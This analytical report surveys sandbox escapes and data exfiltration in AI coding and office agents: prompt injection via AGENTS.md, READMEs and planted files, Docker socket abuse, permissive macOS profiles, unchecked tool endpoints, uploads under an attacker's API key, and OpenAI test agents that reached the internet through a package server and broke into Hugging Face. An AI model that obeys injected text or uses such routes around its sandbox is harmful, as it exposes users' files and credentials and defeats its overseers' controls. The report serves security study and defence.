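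Codex starts each run by loading AGENTS.md, a file developers use to tell agents how to work on a project, and treats it as trusted instructions for the whole session. Meged, the researcher who had broken into the Claude Code and Gemini CLI workflows, got the first run to write an AGENTS.md file. The classification was acceptable, so the check passed, and the second run, which held the token, took the attacker's text as its own instructions. The conference notes describe the first run as having no tools, which is hard to reconcile with its writing a file. Presumably it lacked access to GitHub but could still write in the shared folder.

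In April 2026, Codex kept three folders read-only even when the agent could write to the rest of the project, according to Vaughan's *Configuration-Based Sandbox Escape* (2026). These folders held Git's data and the configuration of Codex and its agents. AGENTS.md has a comparable influence on the next run, but it is an ordinary file outside those folders. Meged told Help Net Security that a list of protected paths is based on assumptions about what needs protection.

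OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the project, made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to the protected files. It also documented the file as an untrusted input (Underhill, 2026, *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*). Separate copies are the more robust part of this fix because they also cover files that nobody has thought to protect. The documentation for OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* gives related advice to make Codex the last step in a job so that later steps don't inherit unexpected changes.

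Workflows outside the three vendors may still have the fault. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee counted more than 100 public repositories with configurations similar to those it had attacked at the vendors. Meged advises teams to trace every path that carries an agent's output, or anything else the agent can change, to a later stage with different privileges.

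### Fixed by Cursor, downgraded by Google

Cohen and colleagues list five of the seven findings as fixed. The four that depend on files in the project had these outcomes:

| What the agent wrote | What ran it outside the sandbox | Product | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Python interpreter | Python extension | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.1.2 |
| Hook settings | Hook engine | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
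| Git metadata in a renamed folder | Git extension | Cursor | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| An editor task | Task runner | Antigravity | Accepted as valid, severity downgraded |

Google also downgraded the finding about Antigravity's permissive sandbox profile. It classified both findings as "other valid security vulnerabilities" and judged them difficult to exploit, since an attack would need social engineering or a user who trusts a repository containing a prompt injection. It patched neither, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, which relies on an earlier report by Neowin.

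How difficult the editor-task attack is depends on four conditions. Hostile text must reach the agent, the model must follow it, the write must be allowed, and the developer must reopen the project. The chance of success is the product

p = p(text arrives) · p(model follows it) · p(write allowed) · p(project reopened)

where each probability assumes that the conditions before it have been met. The write was allowed, because the file was missing from the denylist. Developers restart their editors regularly, and the injected text can end with a request to do so. Hostile text can arrive in a README file, a code comment or a library, all of which agents read as part of their work. A developer does have to trust the project, but people generally trust a project before they work on it.

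The remaining safeguard is the model's own refusal, and the evidence for it is mixed. In Li's README trials, the attack always worked with one model and usually failed with the other. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* showed that text spread through a library's source code could lead Claude Code and Codex, in standard configurations, to run an attacker's code while checking the library for security problems. Neither study tested Antigravity, and a well-trained model may refuse most of the time.

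A low success rate can be enough for an attacker who doesn't care which developer they compromise. Suppose 500 developers open a project that depends on a poisoned library, and the attack has a 1% chance of working on each, independently of the others. The chance that it works on at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Google's argument is more persuasive for an attack on one chosen person.

The argument's deeper weakness is that it counts the injection as an obstacle to the attack. A sandbox exists largely for cases where the model has already followed hostile instructions, so the model's resistance to injection shouldn't count as part of the sandbox's protection. Cursor's flaws also required an injection, yet their published ratings were high, at 8.5 for the hooks and 7.7 for the Python environment. NVD reproduces GitHub's assessment that the Python environment attack has low complexity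 and needs only passive involvement from the user, although it depends on certain conditions being present. A somewhat lower rating for Antigravity would be defensible because its task needs a restart, whereas Cursor's hook fired at the end of the agent's turn. That difference could justify repairing Antigravity's flaw later than the hook, but hardly leaving it unrepaired.

### Blocking writes to configuration files

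Restoring W ∩ X = ∅ requires limiting what the agent can write or what programs outside the sandbox can run. NVIDIA's guidance starts by limiting writes. Its three mandatory controls are to restrict network connections, block writes outside the project, and block writes to configuration files wherever they are. The last control covers hooks, instruction files for agents, and settings that start local tool servers. The guidance says the editor should not offer to approve writes to these files, and only the user may change them, by hand.

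NVIDIA is strict because it expects users who see many approval requests to stop reading them, much as Anthropic observed with its own users. It wants a fresh approval each time an action crosses an isolation boundary and calls a single approval that covers many later runs inadequate. Codex is more permissive. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, a user can approve a type of action for a whole session, and a second agent can approve low-risk requests automatically.

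Blocking these writes would have stopped the hook and the editor task, but it would also stop an agent from setting up a project's build tasks or updating its own instructions, which people ask agents to do. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a configuration file. Cursor had protected Git's configuration and Antigravity had protected most of the sensitive editor settings, but each list had a gap. A rule about configuration files might well miss a Python interpreter, because it is a program. NVIDIA otherwise lets the agent read and write freely within the project, where the interpreter was.

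An allowlist of files that the agent may write would close more gaps than a denylist. Lisichkin considers it the better option but expects it to interrupt real work within the first week. It also leaves the editor's behaviour unchanged, so the agent could still escape the sandbox through any permitted file that the editor runs.

### Putting the whole editor in the sandbox

The Python attack would have achieved much less if the extension had faced the same limits as the agent. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the entire editor and everything it starts, including hooks and tool servers, under a separate user account where possible. It also recommends a virtual machine, so that a flaw in the operating system's kernel does not expose the host. Both measures are optional, while the ban on configuration writes is mandatory, even though the wider sandbox, unlike the ban, does not depend on a complete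 list of dangerous files.

This protection makes more work for the developer, because extensions use saved credentials, network services, debuggers and other programs on the machine, and each of these needs either an exception or a replacement inside the sandbox. Every exception increases what a hijacked agent can reach. NVIDIA therefore also recommends supplying secrets from outside the sandbox only when a task needs them, and clearing out old code and credentials before they accumulate. The protection covers only the editor, so if the developer opens the same folder in an ordinary terminal, programs there may read the same files with full permissions.

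It takes less work for a vendor to restrict one helper at a time. Cohen proposes running hooks under the same sandbox and approval rules as the agent's shell commands. A weaker version is to ask the user before a hook runs, showing both the command and the file it came from. For Git, the editor can turn off helper programs while it looks for repositories. Lisichkin proposes either switching off the automatic search for Python interpreters or stopping the agent from altering the files that make up an environment. Each change removes one known problem but makes the tool somewhat less convenient, and none of them covers helpers that nobody has examined.

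### Recording which files the agent wrote

Cohen and colleagues also want the system to track whether a file came from the user, the original repository or the agent. An editor could then refuse to run an agent's file automatically, whatever its name, and still run tasks the developer wrote. A monitor could raise an alarm when a program outside the sandbox executes something the agent changed, a connection that a log of the agent's process doesn't show.

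Labels showing which files an agent wrote are hard to keep accurate. An agent can change a file through a shell command or a build tool as well as through the harness's own file tool, so the operating system would have to apply the labels. Git does not store them, so a colleague who downloads the project would receive the agent's files unlabelled. In a project where the agent writes most of the code, nearly every file would carry a label, and requests to confirm each one would soon become routine.

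Files from sources other than the agent can also be untrustworthy. According to *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (Vaughan, 2026), NVIDIA's security researchers showed on 20 April 2026 that a compromised library can write an AGENTS.md file. A system that labelled only the agent's files as untrusted would treat that file as safe. Pillar has a commercial interest in this remedy because it sells a product that records where files came from and which programs later use them. Cohen and colleagues give no figures for how many escapes the remedy catches or how many false alarms it raises.

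## Tools and services that the policy check does not cover

The escapes through project files caused harm only after a program outside the sandbox used what the agent had written. In more direct routes, the agent, or a plugin working alongside it, sends a request to a tool or service that the policy check does not cover.

### OpenClaw's second way to call a tool

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and instruct through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Its central program, the gateway, connects a language model to tools that can send mail, control a browser or run commands. Plugins, remote integrations and secondary sessions may bring in hostile text or code, so an operator can confine them to a sandbox with fewer tools.

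OpenClaw filters the available tools through several layers of allow and deny lists before the model can call any of them. According to OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated*, one layer applies only to sandboxed sessions, and a denial in any layer is final. For example, if the sandbox layer denies the browser tool, the model cannot call it in a sandboxed session, even if the other layers allow it.

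The gateway also accepts requests over HTTP to run a single tool directly, with no model involved. Snyk's *Escaping the Agent* (2026), a security company's review of OpenClaw, found that this endpoint built its own list of permitted tools. It merged five layers: a preset profile and the policies for the whole installation, the agent, the chat group and any helper agents. It never merged the sandbox's layer. Write T for the tools that the five layers allow and S for the tools that the sandbox policy allows. The two paths then permitted different sets:

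through the model: T ∩ S

through the endpoint: T

Any tool in T but not in S could still be called. Snyk's examples are the browser, the tool that manages the gateway, and the tool that passes commands to paired devices.

Only callers with valid gateway credentials could use the endpoint. But plugins and integrations, which the sandbox was supposed to limit, can hold these credentials. A plugin that could not get a tool through the model could request it through the endpoint instead. The endpoint had its own check, but that check lacked one of the rules, so the endpoint also implemented the policy incorrectly.

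Snyk submitted changes that make the endpoint look up the sandbox settings for the session named in the request and merge the tool lists in those settings into the final list. OpenClaw's *Tools invoke API* focuses more on who holds the credentials, advising operators to treat access to the endpoint as full operator access, keep the shared password from anyone they don't trust, and run separate gateways for people or programs with different levels of trust. By default, the endpoint now refuses 12 tools even if the session's policy allows them. These include the gateway and device tools from Snyk's examples but not the browser, which an operator has to add to the refused list. For user roles that require a sandbox, the endpoint accepts only sessions recorded as sandboxed.

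This position is coherent, but under it a plugin with the shared password can no longer be considered confined. The documented list of policies that the endpoint applies also omits the sandbox's tool lists. An operator who relies on those tool lists should request a forbidden tool through the endpoint and check that the endpoint refuses.

GitLab's *GHSA-943q-mwmv-hhvh* (2026) describes a separate OpenClaw flaw in the same endpoint, rated 8.8, which by default let callers with credentials create and control other agent sessions. Version 2026.2.14 fixed it. OSV's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026) describes a related flaw in which OpenClaw filtered its core tools before adding tools from outside servers, so a tool that the policy denied could join the list after the check. It was rated medium (4.8), partly because it required both an outside tool source and a policy that should have restricted that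 source.

Since version 2026.4.20, OpenClaw has applied the whole policy, including the sandbox layer, to the outside tools before adding them. The fix works for those tools, but if a developer later adds a third source of tools, someone has to remember to filter it too.

### A search tool that ran before Secure Mode

Secure Mode, the strictest setting in Google's Antigravity editor, restricts network access, blocks writes outside the project and runs shell commands in a sandbox. But Antigravity ran its built-in tools, including one that finds files by name, before it evaluated any of these restrictions.

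*Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) showed that this tool could start other programs. The tool passed the agent's search text to a command-line program without validating it or marking where the program's options ended, so the program interpreted some search text as options, including one that runs another program on the files it finds. The agent could also create files in the project, so injected instructions could have it create a script and then run that script through a search. The demonstration opened the calculator with Secure Mode on and automatic execution of commands off, so even a user with the most cautious settings available would have had neither the sandbox nor a permission request.

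The search tool was permitted but vulnerable, and because Antigravity ran built-in tools before Secure Mode's checks, the tool offered a way around them. Validating the search text would stop this attack but would not protect against flaws in other built-in tools. Putting built-in tools under Secure Mode would limit the damage from all of them. Google received the report on 7 January 2026 and marked the issue as fixed on 28 February. Lisichkin does not report which of the two changes Google made.

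### A macOS sandbox that allowed by default

Antigravity also has a terminal sandbox, which a user can switch on without Secure Mode. On macOS it uses sandbox-exec, a system tool that starts a program under a profile, which is a set of rules on what the program may request from the operating system. The profile's opening line sets the default for requests that no rule covers. In build 1.15.8, Antigravity's profile allowed those requests.

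In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 1*, Lisichkin (2026) found a way out of a macOS sandbox by mounting a file system, which the sandbox profile had no rule against. macOS has a service that opens applications outside the sandbox. To prevent abuse, macOS tags the files that a sandboxed program creates, and the service does not run anything with the tag. Mounting a file system let the agent create an application without the tag. Apple had changed macOS in July 2023 to stop a similar escape, but the change did not prevent this one because the profile allowed every operation needed to meet the new conditions.

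The general problem is easy to state. An escape route is a combination of operations, and a profile contains the agent only if it blocks at least one operation in every route. Write D for the set of blocked operations:

for every escape route e: e ∩ D ≠ ∅

A denylist and an allowlist have to meet the same condition, but meeting it takes much more work for a denylist. Whoever writes a denylist needs a complete inventory of what the operating system offers, including features that are dangerous only in combination, and each system update can make that inventory out of date. For an allowlist, they have to examine only the operations on the list, and a new system feature stays blocked until somebody adds it.

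Developers choose the permissive default because it is easy to maintain and seldom makes a program crash. Lisichkin expects a developer who uses the strict default to spend about a week tracing unexplained hangs to system services that the profile should permit but doesn't.

The escape worked only with Secure Mode off, the terminal sandbox on and commands set to run without approval. Secure Mode is on by default, so Google's decision to downgrade the finding is better supported here than for the editor task, which worked with Secure Mode on. But Lisichkin fairly points out that the users who meet these conditions include people who switched the sandbox on so that they could stop approving every command.

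### Docker on the other side of the sandbox

Codex CLI, Cursor and Gemini CLI use macOS sandbox profiles that block anything not explicitly allowed, which prevented escape through the service that opens applications. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*, Lisichkin (2026) escaped all three sandboxes through Docker Desktop instead. Docker runs programs in containers, which are isolated environments with their own files. A background service with extensive access to the machine runs the containers, and other programs send it requests through a local connection point called a socket.

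The three sandboxes kept the agent from writing outside the project and temporary folders, but they let it run Docker's command-line program and, with network access on, reach Docker's socket. The agent could therefore use Docker as a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, by asking it to start a container with elevated privileges. From inside that container, the agent could read and change the user's home folder. The sandboxes never checked those writes because the agent's own process did not make them.

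Lisichkin sent essentially the same finding to all three vendors and got three different answers. Cursor treated it as a flaw of high severity. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* (2026), it affected Cursor on macOS before version 3.0.0, when the agent ran commands automatically in the sandbox and the machine had Docker Desktop and a related development tool. The rating was 7.7. OpenAI agreed that Codex was not supposed to allow this and paid for the report, but it classified the finding as informational. In its current permissions model, it said, a proxy denies access to such sockets unless the user's active profile explicitly allows it. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk. (In their overview, Cohen and colleagues mark the finding as fixed, which is true only of Cursor.)

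OpenAI's answer is reasonable if users know what they are allowing. Allowing the Docker socket amounts to giving away control of the machine, even though it sounds like a small exception to a network rule. OpenClaw's documentation warns more bluntly that giving a sandbox the Docker socket "effectively hands host control to the sandbox". The Gemini CLI team's answer is the weakest of the three, because a warning in the documentation does not stop an agent from acting on injected text.

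Besides Docker, Cohen and colleagues list package managers, build services, device emulators and local databases, any of which might perform, on an agent's behalf, actions that its sandbox forbids. Whether they can do so depends on the machine, so a vendor cannot find out by testing its product on a clean computer.

### Where penetration-testing agents apply their rules

Penetration testers break into systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, June 2026) examined twelve popular open-source agents that automate this work. Such agents need firm limits because they have attack tools and can attack a stranger's system if they mistake the target.

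The study divides each agent into an orchestrator, which runs the model and issues commands, and a worker, which executes them. The worker is usually a container containing security tools. Seven of the twelve agents had guardrails, meaning rules on what the agent may run or attack. Five used lists of permitted or forbidden commands, and two checked whether a target was within the agreed scope. All seven applied their rules only in the orchestrator.

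RedAmon, one of the agents with a scope check, has a list of about 150 protected domains, including those of governments and financial institutions. It compares the target with the list when the user sets up an operation, and during the operation a language model judges each tool call. Neither check examines the network traffic that leaves the worker. If the agent puts a forbidden command in a script and then asks to run the script, the request does not contain the command.

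An attacker who can run code on the worker does not need the orchestrator. Pasquini and colleagues tested how easily a hostile target could get the worker to run its code, using six models and the prompts and main tools of ten of the agents. The worker ran the target's code in 97.8% of 180 runs, and in the rest the model refused to start the penetration test. Because each combination was run only once, in a common test framework, these figures are better evidence about the models than about the individual products. But they rule out a defence that depends on the worker staying uncompromised. Once the attacker controlled the worker, later commands went straight to it, and none of the seven agents had a guardrail that applied to them.

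The layer at which the policy is checked matters even without an attacker. As in the comparison of monitor positions in *Kairos*, a check in the orchestrator covers only the model's declared actions. A check on the worker's actual connections and file operations would also catch errors such as a badly written script or a model confusing two targets.

The containers were often weak. Attackers gained some form of access to the host machine through ten of the twelve agents, although three of these had no sandbox to escape. DarkMoon gave its worker the Docker socket, and PentAGI's published example configuration gives the socket to its main agent container by default. In Lisichkin's cases the sandbox designers had failed to block access to the socket, whereas the developers of these two agents supplied it themselves.

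### Three remedies and their costs

Complete mediation would require OpenClaw to send every tool request, from the model, the endpoint or anywhere else, through one mandatory enforcement point. The check would have to run after the tool list was complete. This would have prevented the gaps caused by the missing sandbox layer and the tools added late.

Extending the policy check to these tools and services would break things that worked only because nothing checked them. OpenClaw's documentation describes a mild case, in which tools from outside servers have to pass the sandbox policy as well as the general one. After an operator configures a server, sandboxed sessions may still show only the built-in tools until the operator adds the server to a second list and restarts the gateway. A caller whose role requires a sandbox also has to create a session before using the endpoint. Since the policy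 filters tools by name, even a perfect check would not make an agent read-only if the policy permitted the shell.

Applying the same policy to every program the agent starts would have contained Antigravity's search tool. The search program and anything it started would have run inside the sandbox. Docker would have remained a problem, because the agent asks a service that was already running to start the privileged container.

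A uniform policy also works poorly for programs that legitimately need more access than the rest. Some network scanners build their own packets, which containers do not permit by default, and several of the penetration-testing agents solved this by giving the whole worker extra privileges. Pasquini and colleagues would put each such scanner in a separate container and let the model use it only through a narrow interface. The interface for their example scanner does not let it run custom scripts, so testers would lose a useful feature. Someone must also write and maintain an interface for every privileged tool. Stricter rules can easily interfere with ordinary builds, as happened when Commey's ZTAC stopped approved programs from starting others.

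Limits at the operating-system level can cover the services as well. A profile that denies by default and blocks the Docker socket would have stopped both of Lisichkin's macOS escapes, but the agent could then no longer build or test containers, which is routine work in many projects. A filter that allowed ordinary containers and refused privileged ones would permit some of that work, but whoever wrote it would need to know every Docker option that can reach the host, which is the same problem a denylist has. Lisichkin doubts that any profile is enough while the agent's process shares the host's kernel, and recommends stronger isolation, such as gVisor, which intercepts a program's calls to the kernel.

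These operating-system limits cannot replace the check on tools. OpenClaw's gateway sends messages for both the owner and a sandboxed plugin, and their messages look the same at the operating-system level. Only the gateway has the information needed to allow one and refuse the other.

Pasquini and colleagues propose enforcing network rules through an egress proxy outside the worker, with the policy in the orchestrator, where the worker could not change it. RedAmon's list of protected domains would then apply to every connection, including those made by scripts and by an attacker's code. They see little benefit in detailed command rules inside a worker that holds no secrets and that the operator discards after each job, and such rules would slow the agent down. Their design adds several components, and they do not measure its effect on speed. A penetration-testing agent has to be able to attack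 something, so whoever takes over the worker can still use its tools against any address the proxy permits.

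## Data sent out through an approved domain in Claude Cowork

An egress proxy limits an agent to a list of addresses, but an address the agent needs may also provide a way to send data out. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, had this problem. It runs on a user's computer and works on the files in a folder the user selects.

Claude Code can ask its users, most of them developers, to approve a shell command. Many Cowork users couldn't judge such a command, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on their approval. The first version of Cowork ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own Linux kernel and file system. Cowork made the user's work folder available inside the machine and kept saved credentials outside. Anthropic later moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine because Cowork became unusable whenever the machine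 failed to start, but the code the agent writes still runs inside.

Cowork also had a network allowlist. Willison (2026) explained in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the list was meant to stop an agent under an attacker's influence from sending the user's data away. The list had to include api.anthropic.com, the address of the API through which programs use Anthropic's models, because Cowork cannot work without calling the model.

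### An upload to somebody else's account

In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, the security company PromptArmor showed in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* how an attacker could use that entry. In its example, a user connects a folder of confidential property documents and adds a file from the internet that claims to teach Claude how to analyse them. The file contains hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. When the user asks for the analysis, Claude follows the instructions and uploads the largest document it can find to Anthropic's Files API, which stores files for use with Claude. Because the request carries the attacker's key, the document ends up in the attacker's account, and the attacker can then ask Claude about it. Cowork never asks the user for approval during this process.

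PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, for this demonstration. In a second test with a different document, the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 uploaded customer records by the same route. The attack worked on both models, but these tests don't measure how often it would succeed.

Anthropic already knew of the route. Johann Rehberger had found it in the code-execution feature of Claude's chat application and reported it in October 2025, before Cowork existed. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how that earlier attack sent out the user's most recent conversation. Claude often refused to follow the injected text, and Rehberger had to revise it before it worked reliably. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as a model safety issue outside the scope of its programme. Five days later it reversed that decision and blamed a process error. Rehberger had also suggested fixing the problem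 by letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Anthropic had not yet fixed the flaw when PromptArmor published its attack. According to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, Anthropic acknowledged the risk and began updating Cowork's virtual machine.

### Destination, account and operation

The proxy did its job correctly. Its rule covered destinations, and api.anthropic.com was on the list. Write r for a request and D for the set of approved hosts. The rule was:

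applied: allow r if host(r) is in D

Whether the user's files stay private depends on two further facts, namely whose account receives the data and what the request does there. If G is the set of acceptable combinations, the rule needed to be:

needed: allow r if (host(r), account(r), operation(r)) is in G

In this attack, the right server received a request with the wrong key, whereas Docker's flaw with changed kits sent the customer's own key to the wrong server. A rule that checks only the server or only the key will miss one of these attacks.

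This case led Anthropic to regard an allowlist entry as a capability grant. Permission to consult the model had also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account. When assessing a new entry, an administrator should therefore consider what a stranger with an account on that domain could receive, as well as whether a reputable company runs it.

The enforcement point applied the written rule correctly to the request, so the API was a vulnerable permitted surface. Two other gaps in Cowork's network limits had different causes. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the company Armadin found a parameter that overrode the allowlist for a single command and could switch off the filtering entirely. That was an incorrect implementation, because the sender of a request could choose which rule applied to it. Pluto Security points out that Cowork's web search bypasses the network controls. Anthropic documents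 this alternative path, and administrators can close it by turning web search off.

### A token check inside the virtual machine

Anthropic fixed the API flaw by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts all traffic to its API. Each session has its own token, a temporary credential that determines which account a request uses. The proxy passes only requests that carry this token, so a request with the attacker's key fails. The proxy also blocks certain headers, which are extra fields in a request, because they would let the agent make Anthropic's servers fetch something for it.

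Anthropic's servers receive every API request but cannot perform this check. The attacker's key is valid for a real account, and a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other program, so the servers cannot detect that a request came from somebody else's virtual machine and should have carried a different credential. That information is available where the request originates.

This argument rules out the servers, but a proxy on the user's computer, just outside the virtual machine, could presumably identify the source too. Anyone who gains root access (full control) in the virtual machine may be able to tamper with a proxy inside it, which would violate Anderson's first requirement for a reference monitor.

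According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Cowork sessions now run on the company's servers by default, each in a temporary sandbox. All their traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which the agent cannot reconfigure or bypass. Since Anthropic runs both the sandbox and the proxy, it can in principle match each request to its session without putting the check inside the sandbox.

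The token check protects only one domain on the list, Anthropic's own API. Anthropic can require a particular token there because it issues the tokens. It cannot do this for GitHub or the public registries for Python and JavaScript packages, which Pluto Security lists among Cowork's permitted domains on business plans. Anyone with an account can upload material to any of these sites.

### GitHub tools in NVIDIA's OpenShell

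Data left through GitHub in a test of OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for AI agents. Pearl (2026), in *Thinking Outside The Box*, ran the OpenClaw agent in it using NemoClaw, an NVIDIA package then in early alpha. OpenShell's network rules were more specific than Cowork's, because each named both a domain and the programs that could contact it. The default rules let Git and `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, contact GitHub.

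Pearl asked the agent to build a cryptocurrency price tracker from a repository that Pearl had prepared as the attacker. During installation, a script in the repository used the two permitted programs to open a pull request on the attacker's project. The pull request contained OpenClaw's settings file, which included the user's API keys. As in the Cowork attack, the script included the attacker's own credential, so it worked whether or not the user had set up access to GitHub. OpenClaw recognised the script as malicious only after it had run.

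In a second test, a script in a software package looked for combinations of program and domain that the sandbox permitted. It found one that could reach the chat service Discord and used it to send recent commands to the attacker's server there. An administrator who blocked only the route through GitHub would therefore have left this one open. The script also changed the file that holds OpenClaw's standing instructions, and that change would influence later sessions.

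OpenShell enforced its rules correctly in both tests, so the vulnerability was in the access those rules allowed to GitHub and Discord. However, Pearl had to change the default sandbox slightly by installing `gh`, which the rules mentioned but the sandbox did not include, and by completing the Discord rule, which had not named any program.

NVIDIA replied that the attacks were outside the scope of its disclosure programme and that NemoClaw uses OpenShell to limit the impact of prompt injection. Pearl objects that it did not do so here. Pearl's argument is stronger where the stolen keys are concerned. A sandbox can keep an attacker away from the rest of the computer, but these keys were inside it in plain text. If NVIDIA had kept them outside, as Anthropic does with the user's credentials in Cowork, the same attack would have yielded much less.

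The tests don't support Pearl's broad conclusion that a fixed allowlist can never be enough because it cannot assess an agent's intent. (Pearl works at Lasso, which sells security products for AI.) A rule that let the agent write only to the user's own repositories would have stopped the pull request without assessing intent, much as the token check did for Cowork. That rule would also block the pull requests that developers normally use to contribute to other people's projects.

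### SharedRoot

Cowork's virtual machine was also supposed to protect the user's files. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that the only parts of the host visible from inside the virtual machine were the work folder and a folder of Claude's settings. On 23 July security researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed that the agent could also reach the rest of the Mac.

According to The Hacker News, each local session ran under a disposable user account with limited rights, and a filter restricted the requests the session could make to the virtual machine's kernel. But Cowork had mounted the Mac's entire file system inside the virtual machine, with write permission, in a location only root could access. Any flaw that gave the session root access would therefore expose the whole Mac.

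The Linux kernel had such a flaw, CVE-2026-46331, in the code that manages network traffic. Normally only an administrator can reach that code. But Linux lets an ordinary user create a private network and act as its administrator, which was enough to reach the flaw from a Cowork session. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* gives the flaw's severity as nearly eight out of ten.

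In the demonstration, the researchers connected one folder and sent a short message. The agent read and wrote files all over the Mac with the logged-in user's rights, and no permission request appeared. Those rights gave it access to the keys for logging in to other machines and cloud services. Accomplish AI named the flaw SharedRoot and estimated that it affected about 500,000 people who ran Cowork locally on Macs. As in Lisichkin's test of Cursor, the researchers gave the instruction openly instead of hiding it in a document.

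SharedRoot combines two of the three kinds of failure. The kernel was a vulnerable permitted surface, because the session was allowed to use it and it had a flaw. The agent then took an alternative path to the host's files. Cowork enforced its folder rule by giving the session's user access to only the connected folders, but that limit did not apply to a root user who went through the other mount.

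Of the two, the mount did more to cause the escape. Without it, an attacker with root access would have controlled the virtual machine and the connected folders, and could perhaps have disabled the token check, but would have needed another flaw to reach the rest of the Mac. Anthropic wrote in May that the standard components in its products had held up while its own additions had failed. SharedRoot only partly supports this, because the Linux kernel, a standard component, also failed.

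#### Anthropic's response and the researchers' reply

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and did not issue a specific fix, according to The Hacker News. The newer version of Cowork avoids the problem by running in the cloud by default, but people who still ran it locally remained exposed. That group should shrink because Anthropic now keeps local sessions only for existing desktop deployments and, on individual plans, only for tasks that users started on their own device before 6 October 2026.

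Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI argued that fixing this kernel flaw would not be enough because similar flaws regularly appear in the same part of Linux, leaving users who rely on fixes "structurally one bug behind, all the time." Accomplish AI recommended removing kernel features that sessions don't need and sharing only the connected folders with the virtual machine, or at least making the shared file system read-only.

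Sharing only the connected folders is the most valuable of these measures because it would still protect the user's other files when the next kernel flaw appears. The read-only version is much weaker because the agent could still read the user's keys.

Running the agent in the cloud also has drawbacks. Any local file that the agent opens goes to Anthropic's servers, and the agent cannot reach the user's computer when the desktop application is offline. The move does not help a company's security staff observe the agent either, because the software that monitors employees' computers for attacks could not inspect the virtual machine and cannot inspect Anthropic's cloud. Administrators can export records of Cowork's activity, but Anthropic warns that successful data theft may appear in a log as an ordinary, authorised API call.

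### Who maintains the narrower rules

Narrower permissions would have prevented all these attacks, but they also block some legitimate work. Cowork's token check rejects every other key for Anthropic's API, including the user's own. A developer whose program calls Claude with their company's key would presumably have to test it outside Cowork.

Mounting only selected folders can also be inconvenient. One business version of Claude Desktop for Windows mounts a network folder in the sandbox only if the drive was available when the sandbox started. If the user connects the drive later, the agent can open the files, but its shell commands can't reach them until the sandbox restarts. Sharing the whole disk from the start avoids this problem, which may be why Anthropic did so on the Mac.

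Finer rules are also easier to get wrong. Pearl had to edit three of OpenShell's network rules before ordinary functions worked. The rules did not allow OpenAI's API, which Pearl's agent needed for its model. The rule for the JavaScript package registry had the wrong location for a program, and the Discord rule named no program. NVIDIA corrected most of these problems in later versions. But a user who runs into such errors has a reason to widen the rule until the task works, and may never narrow it again.

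On Claude's business plans, an owner of the organisation has to add each outside service's address to the agent's allowlist. Common Paper, a contract service, tells its customers that some of its tools need the agent to upload files to the company's API. If the API's address is not on the allowlist, those uploads fail even though the service is otherwise connected. Once the address is added, the allowlist permits everything the API can do, for any account.

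To permit only the necessary operations, the owner would need to know what each function of the service does and learn of every new one. Anthropic can do this for its own API because it decides which functions exist, but an office administrator with a dozen outside services probably can't. The administrator may also have to maintain several allowlists, since PromptArmor found that vendors differ in where they keep them and what they permit by default. Some entries are added without anyone choosing them. According to Anthropic, leaving product analytics on in a managed configuration of Claude Desktop automatically adds api.anthropic.com to the agent's allowlist.

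In the business version of Claude Desktop, an administrator can restrict which folders users may connect and can make some read-only. Anthropic advises against listing a user's whole home folder, because Claude can read everything in a listed folder, including any keys. Marking the home folder read-only prevents changes in Cowork but not in the application's coding sessions. On Windows, the folder list doesn't confine the shell commands in those sessions. An administrator who tested the rule only in Cowork would overestimate the protection it gives.

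Anthropic avoids much of this work by blocking network access by default for large organisations. This also stops the agent from downloading software packages, so an administrator whose staff need them has to allow access to the package registries and find out what else they accept.

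## The package server that led OpenAI's test agents to the internet

An agent can also get out of a sandbox through an approved service that has its own internet connection. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests reached the internet through a package server and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on how this happened.

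The July tests used ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit vulnerabilities. In each task, the agent must exploit a specified vulnerability in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. As in the tests by AISI and Anthropic, OpenAI had switched off its filters against cyber misuse.

Under the designed policy, the agents had no direct internet access. They could install software only through Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI ran inside its research network. Some other research jobs could also read web pages through a centrally controlled service called WebCache.

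### A server with its own connection

OpenAI permitted the server because an agent that cannot install the libraries it needs will fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. Artifactory supplied them without letting agents contact the public registries. When an agent requested a package, the server fetched it from outside, kept a copy and passed it on. OpenAI also expected this to be more reliable than sending every request to a public registry.

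The server could do this only because it had an internet connection. As GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) explains, an allowlist gives a workload the reach of any destination it can take over. Write N(x) for the set of addresses that x can contact. The policy limited N(agent) to a few internal services. If the agent can decide where the server sends its requests, the agent's reach R becomes:

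R = N(agent) ∪ N(server)

According to GitLab, N(server) was the whole internet. Containing the agents therefore depended on Artifactory handling every request correctly, including requests from models that OpenAI was testing on how well they could break software.

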